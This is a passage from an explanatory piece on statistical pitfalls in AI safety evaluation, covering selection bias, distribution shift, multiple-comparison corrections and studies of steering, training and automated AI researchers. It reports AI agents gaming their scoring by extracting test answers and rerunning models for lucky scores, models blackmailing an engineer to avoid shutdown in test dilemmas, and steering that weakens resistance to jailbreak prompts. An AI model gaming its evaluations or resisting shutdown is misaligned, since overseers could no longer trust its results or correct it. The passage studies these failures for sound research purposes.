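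### Scoring one configuration on three sets of prompts

A researcher can separate selection bias from distribution shift by scoring the frozen configuration on three sets:

1. the development set
2. fresh prompts from the same source
3. prompts from a new source, such as a benchmark that another team wrote

If G is the gain over the unmodified model on each set, the total drop has two parts:

$$G_{\text{dev}} - G_{\text{new}} = \underbrace{(G_{\text{dev}} - G_{\text{same}})}_{\text{selection}} + \underbrace{(G_{\text{same}} - G_{\text{new}})}_{\text{shift}}$$

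Suppose an intervention cuts harmful answers by 18 percentage points on the development set, 9 on fresh prompts from the same source and 4 on prompts from a new source. The first drop, of 9 points, is due to overfitting to the development set, and the second, of 5 points, is due to the change in prompts.

Both figures are estimates. If each fresh set has 200 prompts and the intervention changes a quarter of the verdicts, the gain on each set has a standard error of about 3.5 points. The development gain is a known number, so only the fresh prompts make the overstatement uncertain, and its 95% interval runs from about 2 to 16 points. The estimate of shift compares two uncertain gains, so its interval is wider, from about −5 to 15 points. The researcher can conclude that the development score was too high, but not that the intervention works less well on the new source. If the measured difference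 stayed at 5 points, each fresh set would need about 750 prompts for the 95% interval to exclude zero.

Some of the 9 points may also come from development prompts that happened to be easy to improve, which would have raised every candidate's gain. To check, the researcher can score a random sample of all the candidates on the fresh prompts. If their average gain also drops by about 9 points, the development prompts were unusually easy. If the average holds steady while the winner's gain drops, the drop comes from picking the candidate with the best development score.

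When a developer updates the model, running the intervention on both versions with the same fresh prompts shows how much of the gain depends on the model version. If the prompts and the model change together, either could have caused the loss.

### What happened when researchers rebuilt ImageNet

Two studies from 2019 suggest that selection is seldom the main problem. By then, researchers had spent almost ten years comparing image classifiers on the same two test sets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and had often tuned their classifiers on those images. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues followed the original procedures to build new test sets of 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019). Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on the new CIFAR-10 set and by 11 to 14 on the new ImageNet set.

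They considered three explanations:

- an "adaptivity gap", because researchers had tuned their classifiers on the old images
- a "distribution gap", because the new images differed systematically from the old ones
- random sampling error in the new set

Sampling error was at most about one point with 10,000 images, so it couldn't explain the drop. But one classifier's scores on an old and a new set aren't enough to separate the effect of adaptivity from that of a difference in the images, so Recht and colleagues compared dozens of classifiers from different years.

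Later classifiers lost slightly less accuracy on the new test sets than earlier ones, even though they had benefited from more rounds of tuning on the original test images. If that tuning had caused the drop, they should have lost more. AlexNet, an early neural network, fell from 56.5% on the original ImageNet test set to 44.0% on the new one, while the best classifier fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. Each extra point on the original test sets corresponded to about 1.1 extra points on the new ImageNet set and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 set. The ranking of the classifiers hardly changed.

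Small choices in data collection had a large effect on accuracy. Recht and colleagues paid workers to pick out the photos that showed a given object, then built three ImageNet test sets from the same pool of candidates. Average accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original test set when they matched how often workers selected the original images. It was 3.2 points lower when they required at least 70% of workers to have selected each image, and 2.1 points higher when they used only the most frequently selected images.

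Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues later found a statistical bias in the matching (*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, 2020). After they remeasured the selection rates and corrected the bias, only 3.6 ± 1.5 points of an 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

Safety researchers face the same difficulty when they run out of prompts and write more in the same style. The new prompts may be unintentionally harder or easier. It is safer to collect one large pool and split it at random before tuning begins.

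Recht and colleagues acknowledged that tuning might have inflated every classifier's old score by a similar amount, which their comparison couldn't detect. To rule that out, they would have needed a second test set drawn at random from the original pool.

### Kaggle's public and private scores

Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests, usually divides its test sets at random in this way. Competitors see their scores on the public part throughout the contest, and their scores on the private part decide the winner. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, also from 2019) compared the two scores in 120 contests with at least 1,000 submissions each.

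They found little overfitting. In most of the 34 contests scored by accuracy, the average difference between public and private scores was under two points and about as likely to be negative as positive. Overfitting should be worst among submissions with the highest public scores, so they also examined the top 10%. In the four accuracy contests with the most submissions, this group's public and private scores differed by at most about one point.

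*AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) cites both results as surprising evidence that heavy reuse of test data did little harm to rankings. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) also attributes the ImageNet and CIFAR-10 drops largely to shift, but notes that tuning on test data is common and makes overfitting possible. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) found that public and private scores generally moved together during a contest, though both could vary considerably.

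### Why small development sets are different

The test sets in these studies were far larger than a typical development set for a safety intervention. The Kaggle contest with the most submissions, among those scored by accuracy, had 35,247 of them, but its public test set had 249,344 examples. The table shows how much the best candidate would appear to improve, on average, if no candidate had a real effect, their errors were independent, and each changed a fifth of the verdicts.

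| Examples | Candidates | Average false gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 249,344 | 35,247 | 0.4 |
| 10,000 | 110 | 1.1 |
| 200 | 110 | 8.0 |
| 50 | 110 | 16.1 |

The low overfitting on Kaggle is therefore what the winner's curse predicts, because luck can't add much to a score on a quarter of a million examples, even for the best of tens of thousands of candidates.

Roelofs and colleagues found five accuracy contests with larger gaps and treated them as outliers. One had a split that wasn't truly random. In another, about 4,000 test examples came from only seven people. The other three had a public or private set of 90, 100 or 209 examples, which are common sizes in safety research. These contests aren't clear cases of overfitting, because small sets also make both scores noisy and the gap narrowed among the best submissions. But they show that the reassuring result doesn't extend to small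 sets. Roelofs and colleagues tentatively suggest using at least 10,000 examples to protect against overfitting from reuse.

The models that Recht and colleagues compared also varied widely, with original ImageNet accuracies from 21% to 83%. Noise was only about a percentage point, so the shrinkage factor described earlier was close to one. In a steering grid, many settings perform nearly equally well, so luck has more influence on their ranking.

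The objection is still right that distribution shift matters. Roelofs and colleagues concluded that shift may be a more pressing problem than test-set reuse, and several safety studies have found gains that hold on familiar prompts but not on unfamiliar ones.

### Steering that failed on adversarial prompts

Raj's out-of-domain tests showed that steering can lose part of its intended effect on a new topic. Steering can also keep its intended effect but cause harm on prompts that the researchers didn't use for tuning. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) used five steering methods to try to reduce over-refusal in four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters.

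They built the steering directions from 256 examples, which included refusals of plainly harmful requests. They chose the strength from five values, using 100 validation examples to find the largest gap between compliance with harmless requests and with harmful ones. The tuning therefore penalised settings that made the model answer plainly harmful requests.

Goyal and Daumé then tested the steered models on harmless prompts from the same source and from a new one, on plainly harmful requests, and on harmful requests with adversarial text added to bypass the model's safeguards. The table shows the changes for mean-difference steering, in percentage points. Safety is one minus a judge model's harmfulness score.

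| Model | Harmless prompts answered, same source | Harmless prompts answered, new source | Safety, plainly harmful requests | Safety, adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +8 | +15 | −4 | −28 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +10 | +34 | −2 | −16 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +32 | +31 | −8 | −15 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +18 | +19 | +4 | −16 |

The reduction in over-refusal carried over fully to the new source. Safety on plainly harmful requests mostly held, although the 8-point fall in the smaller Llama model was statistically significant. But safety on adversarial prompts fell in all four models. In the larger Llama, steering lowered it from an already low 55% to 27%.

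The other methods had the same problem. Safety on adversarial prompts fell by 5 to 30 points in all 20 combinations of method and model. It fell by 9 to 25 points even with a method that removes the part of the steering direction that overlaps with genuine refusal.

Selection bias is an unlikely explanation, because the search over strengths was short and the refusals mostly survived on fresh requests from the same source. The loss of refusals appeared only when the type of prompt changed. Goyal and Daumé found that adversarial text moved harmful requests closer to harmless ones in Qwen2.5's internal activations. Steering that makes the model more willing to answer harmless requests can then also make it more willing to answer harmful requests disguised by such text.

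A researcher who compared only over-refusal across the three sets would have missed this. Every measure that matters for safety needs its own comparison, including those the intervention isn't supposed to change. Adding adversarial prompts to the development set would help, but Goyal and Daumé warn that the result might not carry over to new attacks.

Some steering defences do carry over to new types of attack. In *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026) steered four models to resist adversarial prompts. They found the relevant autoencoder features by comparing activations on the same harmful request with and without the adversarial text, using five types of attack. Steering with these features also improved safety against seven types of attack that they had not used to find them. On all four models, it gave a better balance of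 safety and usefulness against these seven types than mean-difference steering did.

The two studies had different aims, so their results don't conflict. Goyal and Daumé used data without adversarial prompts to make models more willing to answer, while Assogba and colleagues used several types of attack from the start to make models more resistant to them.

### Training on cases that resemble the test

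Changes to a model's training can fail in the same way. One of Anthropic's evaluations puts a model in fictional dilemmas where it can pursue its goal unethically, such as by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of training the company's Claude Sonnet 4 model to behave better in these dilemmas.

The researchers first generated thousands of similar dilemmas and trained the model on about 10,000 responses in which it behaved well. Misbehaviour on the evaluation fell from 22% to 15%. It fell to about 3% when the responses also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, and to about 1% when the researchers used almost three times as much of this data.

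But this training did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations. The evaluation had the same structure as the training data, so a low score showed mainly that the model could handle that kind of dilemma. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much less common in general.

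They had more success with a dataset they call "difficult advice", in which the user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. Training on 3 million tokens of this data reduced misbehaviour on the original evaluation about as much as training on 85 million tokens of data that resembled the evaluation. The model trained on difficult advice also did better on the wider assessment.

Unfamiliar training data alone did little to reduce misbehaviour. Claude drafted the advice, then rewrote it to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave. Without the rewrite, misbehaviour on the evaluation was 19%, barely lower than with no extra training.

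Documents about the constitution and fictional stories about well-behaved AI systems also carried over. Together they cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. In a separate experiment, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

Kutasov and colleagues compared many datasets on the same evaluation, so some of the lowest rates are probably slightly too low. But selection can't easily explain the main pattern. Training on dilemmas similar to the evaluation's produced a large improvement on the evaluation and none on the audits, as we would expect from distribution shift. They report a similar pattern in released models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such dilemmas, had a blackmail rate near zero but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.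 That comparison is weaker evidence because the two models differ in many other ways.

### Automated researchers and a score of 0.97

AI agents can now test hundreds of interventions with little human help, which makes both selection and shift harder to control. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) describes the risk that an agent may gradually adapt to the particular validation examples, because it sees each model's validation score before deciding what to try next. *AIRA_2* (2026), a study of agents that enter machine-learning contests, attributes part of the gap between validation and test scores to using the same validation set to guide the search and pick the winner.

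In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, reported a search of this kind by nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had to find ways of training a strong model using only the judgments of a weaker one, as a stand-in for humans supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The score was the performance gap recovered:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student's accuracy} - \text{weak teacher's accuracy}}{\text{accuracy with correct labels} - \text{weak teacher's accuracy}}$$

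A score of 0 means the student did no better than its teacher, and 1 means it did as well as a student trained on correct labels. On a task of predicting which chat response people prefer, two human researchers reached 0.23 after spending seven days tuning existing methods. The agents reached 0.97 after five days, working a combined 800 hours.

That figure is a development score. The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that "essentially our test set is a validation set". Some agents trained a model with many random seeds, kept the one that scored best, and used it to train the next round of models. Others worked out the correct answers to test questions by changing one prediction at a time and checking how the score changed. The earlier formulas for false gains don't cover this second tactic, because the agent is extracting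 the answers instead of selecting a candidate that scored well by chance.

Wen and colleagues then tried two of the methods on mathematics and coding tasks. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the same work, reports that the best method recovered 0.94 of the gap on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, about twice the human baseline for coding. The other method scored 0.75 on mathematics but lowered performance on coding.

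Wen and colleagues kept the methods the same but allowed the settings to be retuned for each task. The results are therefore good evidence that the best method can work on other tasks, but they don't show how one frozen configuration would have done. The lower coding score also can't show how much of the 0.97 came from selection, because that would require chat examples the agents had never used for scoring.

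Test problems from a new source can also share the weaknesses of the old ones. On the mathematics task, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it ignored the weak teacher and chose that answer. Methods that used such patterns also did well on harder problems from other competitions, because the same patterns held there. Anthropic disqualified these entries, but the test on new problems had not exposed them.

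### The trial on a production model

Wen and colleagues also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's training system. The gain was 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

According to the technical report, this trial used a method that had scored 0.78 on the chat task, although Anthropic describes it in its summary as the agents' most effective method. The trial therefore provides no direct evidence about whether the 0.97 method would work on a production model.

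It's unclear why the 0.78 method failed, because the model, the data and the training system all changed at once. Wen and colleagues suspect that the way they asked Claude Sonnet 4 to choose between two responses gave the method too little useful information, but they tried only one way of asking. Running the method on the original chat data with the new model, and on the new data with the original model, would have helped separate the causes.

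### What changed in the follow-up

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reported better results on a different problem. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods that would reduce ten kinds of failure in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with adversarial prompts. For all ten, the top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. If the methods had no effect and each comparison were a coin toss, this would happen about once in a thousand tries.

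The agents' task and access to the test differed in several ways:

| | April 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Target of the search | One chat task | Three to five benchmarks for each failure |
| What agents submitted | Predictions for each test example | A trained model |
| Hidden test during the search | None for the chat task | One benchmark for each failure |
| Further tests | Mathematics, coding and Claude Sonnet 4 | Automated audits and larger open models |

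Chen and colleagues combined the benchmark scores with a geometric mean, which falls to zero if any benchmark fails to improve, so a method could succeed only by improving all of them. Agents also had to submit a whole model, which prevented them from working out answers one at a time.

To test whether the variety of benchmarks mattered, Chen and colleagues ran a search on a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in the text it is processing. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap to a perfect score on that benchmark. On two others, it closed 2.0% of the gap in one case and widened it by 11.9% in the other.

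Chen and colleagues repeated this with three teams that each tuned on a different benchmark for refusing harmful requests. On the benchmarks they were not tuned on, the winning methods changed scores by close to zero on average. Luck probably explains only a small part of the gap between these results and the gains on the tuned benchmarks. The benchmarks had around 200 examples on average, and Chen and colleagues had chosen models with plenty of room to improve, so the gains were probably much larger than selection alone would produce. The methods produced real improvements, but only on the benchmark each was tuned on.

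Some hidden benchmarks were newer to the agents than others. The hidden test for hallucination was a separate dataset, but the one for power-seeking used unseen games from a benchmark the agents were already tuning on. Success on all ten therefore includes some tests drawn from nearly the same source as the tuning data.

Chen and colleagues also ran audits in which another model invented new scenarios and talked to the trained model over several turns. They had used the hidden benchmark to choose which leading method to audit, but used the audits only for testing. Models trained with the chosen methods behaved better than the untrained models for almost every type of failure and conversation length. Most of the benefit held for models with up to 4.7 times as many parameters, but these were still open models, not production systems.

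For two failures, they audited methods from different parts of the leaderboard. The audit scores run from 1 to 10, and lower is safer.

| Method | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| 1st percentile | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the median | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Nearly all the improvement in the audits came from reaching the middle of the leaderboard, and the winner's extra lead on the benchmarks brought little or no further gain. The winner's curse would produce this pattern if luck accounted for much of that lead, but real improvements may also shrink or matter less in the audits. Chen and colleagues say four methods per failure are too few to tell. They also acknowledge that the winner's benchmark score is inflated because it is the best of about 150.

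Some agents tried to exploit the noise. Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of 1,601 methods for cheating, and in 26 of those the agent had rerun the same model hoping for a better score. One lucky rerun reached the top three on its leaderboard, but none became a reported result.

The capability check was also fairly loose. Instruction-following scores fell in all ten main runs, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, but the methods still passed because the check used only 200 prompts and had wide intervals.

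In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 generated training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After more than 50 attempts, the best version reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. This setup is closer to production than the other experiments, but the 65% is a development score, because it comes from the same kind of audit whose score the agent was trying to raise.

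## What do many comparisons do to a claimed safety gain?

Researchers usually support a claimed safety gain with a significance test. The test gives a p-value, which is the chance of seeing a gain at least that large if the intervention did nothing. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as a success, so a setting with no effect passes 5% of the time. If a researcher tests 20 such settings and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false success is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

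The family-wise error rate is the chance of at least one false positive in a set of tests. For independent tests at the 5% level, it is 10% with two tests, 23% with five, 40% with ten and 99.6% with the 110 configurations in Hundia and colleagues' grid. These figures are for one-sided tests, which can detect only an improvement. A two-sided test can also detect harm, so its chance of falsely showing an improvement is only 2.5%, and the chance of at least one false improvement reaches 40% with 20 tests.

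### Tests that share prompts and a baseline

Configurations in a sweep share prompts and a baseline, so their tests are rarely independent. The table shows how correlation affects 20 one-sided tests of useless settings, assuming every pair of tests is equally correlated. A correlation of 0.5 matches the earlier examples in which configurations share half of their error variance.

| Correlation between tests | Chance of at least one false success |
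|---|---|
| 0 | 64% |
| 0.5 | 34% |
| 0.9 | 14% |
| 1 | 5% |

In every row, the average number of false successes per search is one. Correlation makes false successes occur together, so fewer searches have any, but each of those searches has more. At a correlation of 1, either all 20 settings pass or none does. Good results at several neighbouring strengths are therefore weak confirmation if those strengths produce nearly the same answers.

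Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, studied developers who privately score several variants of a model and publish only the best. Their main example used 27 variants because *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) had found one company privately testing that many before releasing a model. In their calculations, the best of 27 related variants had to beat its rival by the same margin as the best of 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how similar the variants were. Outsiders usually don't know how many variants were tested or how similar they were, so Yang and Chen report how many hidden variants a published lead could withstand at each level of similarity.

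### Where comparisons hide

Freezing a configuration before the test removes only the comparisons between settings. Researchers can still make many others:

- several benchmarks for the same behaviour, with the clearest result in the abstract
- several models, with the failures in an appendix or left out
- more than one judge, or more than one threshold for calling an answer harmful
- different prompt templates or sampling temperatures
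- subgroups of prompts, such as one category of harm or one language
- different stopping points, such as adding prompts until the result is significant or choosing among training checkpoints

Suppose a researcher tests one frozen configuration on two models and three benchmarks, with two judges and two prompt templates. That gives 24 results, and the researcher could report any of them as the main finding. The results are correlated, particularly when two judges score the same answers, but a reader who sees only one of the 24 can't tell how much of it is due to luck.

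*Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) found that the ranking of language models varied substantially between subjects within a single benchmark, MMLU. A researcher who reports only some subjects can therefore change which model comes first.

### Choices made after seeing the data

Psychologists measured the effect of flexible analysis choices before safety researchers faced them. *False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) reports a real experiment in which students listened to either "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles or a control song. In the analysis, the students who heard the Beatles were almost a year and a half younger than the control group, with a p-value of 0.04. The finding was false, since a song can't change anyone's age. It came from choices about what to measure, what to adjust for and when to stop collecting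 data.

They then simulated 15,000 experiments with no real effect and counted how often at least one of the available analyses was significant at the 5% level. The middle column of the table adds a rough equivalent from safety research.

| Choice in the simulation | Equivalent in a safety test | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Two measures correlated at 0.5, or their average | Two judges, or their average score | 9.5% |
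| Ten more people per group if the first 20 gave no significant result | More prompts after a disappointing test | 7.7% |
| Adjusting for gender, or letting the effect differ by gender | Doing the same with prompt category | 11.7% |
| Dropping one of three conditions, or none | Leaving out one of three strengths | 12.6% |
| All four | All four | 60.7% |

Testing the data repeatedly as it is collected also increases the chance of a false positive. A researcher who started with ten people per group, tested after adding each person per group, and stopped at either significance or 50 people per group got a false positive 22% of the time.

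Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argue that the multiple comparisons problem can arise even when a researcher runs only one test, if different data would have led to a different test. Suppose a steering method makes no clear difference on the whole frozen set, but harmful answers about cybercrime fall. The researcher notices that the construction set contained many cybercrime prompts, finds the result plausible, tests only that category, and gets a significant result. If the reduction had appeared on prompts about weapons, or only on long prompts, the researcher could probably have found a plausible explanation for that too. The p-value does not account for the tests the researcher would have run on different data.

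Gelman and Loken regret describing this as "fishing", because the word suggests that researchers knowingly try one test after another. They think most researchers make a reasonable choice for the data in front of them. They also say that having many possible comparisons would matter much less when real differences are large, samples are large and measurements are precise. For example, the effect on retractions that Yang and Jia found was so large that hardly any choice of analysis could have produced it by luck.

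Statistical corrections don't solve this problem, because they depend on the number of tests, and with forking paths that number is not definite. Researchers therefore have to fix the list of tests in advance or replicate the finding on new data.

### Bonferroni, Holm and the false-discovery rate

When the number of tests is known, the simplest correction is Bonferroni's, which divides the allowed 5% chance of a false positive equally among them. With five tests, a p-value must be at most 0.01 to count as significant. The chance of at least one false positive can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, so it is at most 5 × 1% = 5%, however the tests are correlated.

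Holm (1979), in *A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure*, improved on this with a rule that gives the same guarantee but never finds fewer significant results:

1. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, up to 0.05 for the largest.
3. Stop at the first p-value above its threshold. That result and all those after it are not significant.

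Holm's thresholds can loosen because only tests of effects that aren't real can produce false positives. Suppose three of the five effects aren't real. By Bonferroni's argument, there is at most a 5% chance that any of those three has a p-value of 0.05/3 or less. At most two real effects can come before the first of the three in the sorted list, so Holm's threshold for it is at most 0.05/3. The chance of a false positive therefore stays within 5%.

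Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed the less strict goal of limiting the false-discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among results declared significant. The share counts as zero if no results are significant. Their method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 × 1/m, where m is the number of tests, the second smallest with 0.05 × 2/m, and so on. It then finds the largest p-value within its threshold and declares that result and all those with smaller p-values significant. Their proof assumes independent tests, so it does not automatically cover tests that share prompts and a baseline.

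In an invented example, a researcher tests one frozen intervention on five benchmarks of harmful prompts.

| Benchmark | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | False-discovery threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.004 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.011 | 0.01 | 0.0125 | 0.02 |
| C | 0.024 | 0.01 | 0.0167 | 0.03 |
| D | 0.045 | 0.01 | 0.025 | 0.04 |
| E | 0.210 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

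Without correction, the intervention succeeds on four benchmarks. With Bonferroni's method, it succeeds only on A. With Holm's method, it succeeds on A, because the p-value of 0.004 is below the threshold of 0.01, and on B, because 0.011 is below 0.0125. Testing stops at C, because 0.024 is above 0.0167. With the false-discovery method, the intervention succeeds on A, B and C.

A researcher can also report Holm's result as adjusted p-values by multiplying the smallest p-value by five, the next by four and so on, and raising any adjusted value that is lower than the previous one to match it. The adjusted values are 0.020, 0.044, 0.072, 0.090 and 0.210, and readers can compare each with 0.05.

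### Choosing a correction

Family-wise control suits a claim that would be wrong if even one of its results were false. Benjamini and Hochberg give the example of comparing several new treatments with a standard one and choosing a single winner from those that look significantly better. Choosing a steering configuration to deploy is the same kind of decision. Holm's method is a better default here than Bonferroni's and needs no extra assumptions.

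False-discovery control suits screening, where a second test will follow and a few false leads are acceptable. A researcher might use it to narrow 1,000 autoencoder features to a list worth steering. It can also suit a conclusion that rests on many outcomes together. Benjamini and Hochberg reanalysed a trial of a heart-attack treatment that had made 15 comparisons in one group of outcomes. The reported reduction in deaths had a p-value of 0.0095. This failed family-wise control under Bonferroni's threshold of 0.0033 but passed false-discovery control, which set a threshold of 0.013 for that result.

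A claim needs no correction for multiple comparisons if the intervention must pass every one of several tests to count as successful. For such a claim to be false, the intervention must pass at least one test by luck, without having a real effect on it, and the chance of that is at most 5%. Adding tests makes the claim harder to establish. Correction is needed when passing any one of the tests is enough.

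Corrections can also hide side effects. Suppose a researcher checks ten capability benchmarks and reports harm only if a loss is significant after Bonferroni's correction. A real loss then has to reach a p-value of 0.005 instead of 0.05, so the intervention looks safer because the researcher ran more checks. Holm notes that failing to reject a hypothesis is not a discovery, because the method doesn't limit the chance of missing a real effect. It is better to test for harm separately from gains and to require evidence that any loss is small, as Raj did with the limits on capability loss.

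### What correction costs

A stricter threshold makes a real gain harder to detect. The table starts with a test that would detect a given gain 80% of the time if it were the only test run. It then applies Bonferroni's correction for different numbers of two-sided tests, using a normal approximation.

| Tests | Threshold for each | Chance of detecting the gain | Prompts needed to get back to 80% |
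|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 80% | the original number |
| 4 | 0.0125 | 62% | 1.4 times as many |
| 20 | 0.0025 | 41% | 1.9 times as many |
| 110 | 0.00045 | 24% | 2.4 times as many |

*Methods to adjust for multiple comparisons* (Vickerstaff, Omar and Ambler, 2019) reports the same drop, from about 80% to 62%, in simulated clinical trials with four unrelated outcomes. Holm's method kept the figure at 73%, because all four effects were real and each success loosened the threshold for the next. If only one effect is real, Holm's method has little advantage. Its confidence intervals are also no narrower than Bonferroni's, which matters to a developer who needs to know the size of a gain.

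Both methods are stricter than necessary when tests are highly correlated. Resampling methods reduce this excess strictness by estimating the correlation from the data. *Permutation‐based multiple testing corrections for P‐values and confidence intervals* reports simulated trials in which one such method gave moderately narrower intervals than Holm's while still controlling the error rate.

A frozen test set removes most of the need to correct for many comparisons. The researcher can compare all 110 configurations on the development set without claiming that any of them is significant, then test only the chosen one on the frozen set at the ordinary 0.05 threshold. This works only if the frozen result has one main measure, one judge and one group of prompts. If the researcher picks among 24 versions of that result, they must correct for those comparisons too.

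### Evaluation settings that change which model looks safer

Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *SafetyRepro*, measured how much the evaluation itself can change a verdict. They compared three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Qwen2.5, Mistral and Yi-1.5) on five benchmarks related to alignment. Besides TruthfulQA, these were BBQ and CrowS-Pairs for social bias, ToxiGen for implicit hate speech, and XSTest for over-refusal. They varied four evaluation settings:

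- the prompt template (four versions)
- how the model picks its next token (always the likeliest, or random sampling at one of two temperatures)
- the number of worked examples in the prompt (none, three or five)
- the scoring method (reading the answer from the model's text, or comparing the probabilities of fixed answers)

Some combinations were not possible, so the final grid had 612 cells, each giving one model's score on one benchmark with one set of evaluation settings. All three models shared 48 sets of settings on each of four benchmarks and 12 on CrowS-Pairs. The questions stayed the same throughout, with 292 to 295 per benchmark.

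For each pair of models, Li and colleagues calculated the share of settings that reversed the pair's usual order. The middle column gives this share for the pair that reversed most often on each benchmark. The last column shows how many of the six possible orderings of the three models appeared.

| Benchmark | Settings that reversed the usual verdict | Orderings that appeared |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 47.9% | 5 of 6 |
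| BBQ | 43.8% | 4 of 6 |
| ToxiGen | 35.4% | 5 of 6 |
| XSTest | 29.2% | 6 of 6 |
| CrowS-Pairs | 25.0% | 3 of 6 |

On every benchmark, changing the evaluation settings could reverse a comparison between two models. On XSTest, an evaluator could have produced all six possible orderings of the three models by choosing different settings. One of those orderings appeared only with the higher sampling temperature, which is a less standard choice.

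Fixing one setting sometimes made the results much more consistent. When Li and colleagues scored TruthfulQA only by comparing answer probabilities, all 12 remaining combinations of settings gave the same ordering. On ToxiGen, the same restriction still left a pair whose verdict reversed in 41.7% of settings.

They also ran Qwen2.5 through three popular software packages with nominally the same set-up. The scores differed by up to 21.7 percentage points on TruthfulQA and 22.7 on BBQ. Most safety gains in this literature are smaller than that, so a researcher who took the baseline score from one package and the steered score from another couldn't distinguish them from a difference between packages. The scores differed partly because the packages measure different things. For example, one compares the probabilities of complete answers, while another compares the probabilities of the letters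 A to D. Each package also drew its own sample of 300 questions, so the software alone may not explain the gaps.

The main experiment covers only three fairly small models, compressed to run on consumer hardware, and one sample of questions per benchmark, with no jailbreak tests. Li and colleagues fixed the settings and the measure in advance but chose which results to highlight afterwards. They say the maximum figures would need a correction for multiple tests to support wider conclusions.

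The study also counts a reversal however small the difference in scores, so two nearly equal models could often swap places even if no setting had much effect. It compares different models rather than one model with and without an intervention. A new template may affect both versions of one model similarly, which would make the comparison more stable, but the study didn't test this.

### A different judge or baseline

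The choice of judge or baseline can also reverse a conclusion. Luo and colleagues compared switching off refusal features with mean-difference steering to see which produced more coherent harmful answers for the same amount of change to the activations.

On Gemma 2 9B, switching off features did 7 to 10 percentage points better than steering at every layer, but 3 to 29 points worse than steering only at the layer containing the features. Steering at every layer was easy to beat because it spread the same total change thinly across the layers.

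On the smaller Gemma 2 2B, which method scored higher for harmful answers depended on the judge. One judge rated 47.7% of answers coherent and harmful with the top 1,600 features switched off, compared with 42.3% with steering. A second judge, which checks whether the answer completes the harmful request, gave rates of 0.8% and 36.3% for the same outputs.

These reversals are too large to be due to chance, so neither Holm's method nor a larger test set would remove them. The researcher's only options are to justify the choice of judge and baseline or to report the result with each reasonable alternative.

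### A set of plausible winners

Tests against a baseline don't show which of several candidates is best. *The Leaderboard Lottery* (2026) found that, in simulations based on data from a large public leaderboard of language models, the reported winner was the best model only 0 to 58% of the time, depending on the conditions. A separate confidence interval for each model doesn't help, because it doesn't account for choosing the highest score.

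The paper recommends reporting a set of plausible winners that has at least a 95% chance of containing the best model. A simple version for steering configurations would work like this:

1. Score all the configurations on the same prompts.
2. Resample the prompts many times with replacement, keeping all the verdicts on each prompt together.
3. For each configuration, use the resamples to find how large a lead its strongest rival would get from luck alone in only 5% of cases.
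4. Drop the configuration if a rival's actual lead is larger than that. Otherwise, keep it in the set.

On six tasks modelled on the leaderboard, the sets contained 8 to 35 models. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues found similar ties with a different method in *SOTA or Luck?* (2026). Twelve of the 14 benchmarks they studied had more than one entry at the top. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks, 13 of 173 entries shared the top tier. When they resampled those tasks, the two joint leaders each stayed first about 30% of the time, and the third-placed entry came first 26% of the time.

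A success rate of 0 to 58% means that a small lead is weak evidence of which model is better. It doesn't mean that users picked bad models, because a winner that isn't truly the best may still be nearly as good. Multiple comparisons are often not the main problem. Yang and Chen checked 394 claims that one model beat the next on a leaderboard, and 391 lacked statistical support even before any correction for selection.

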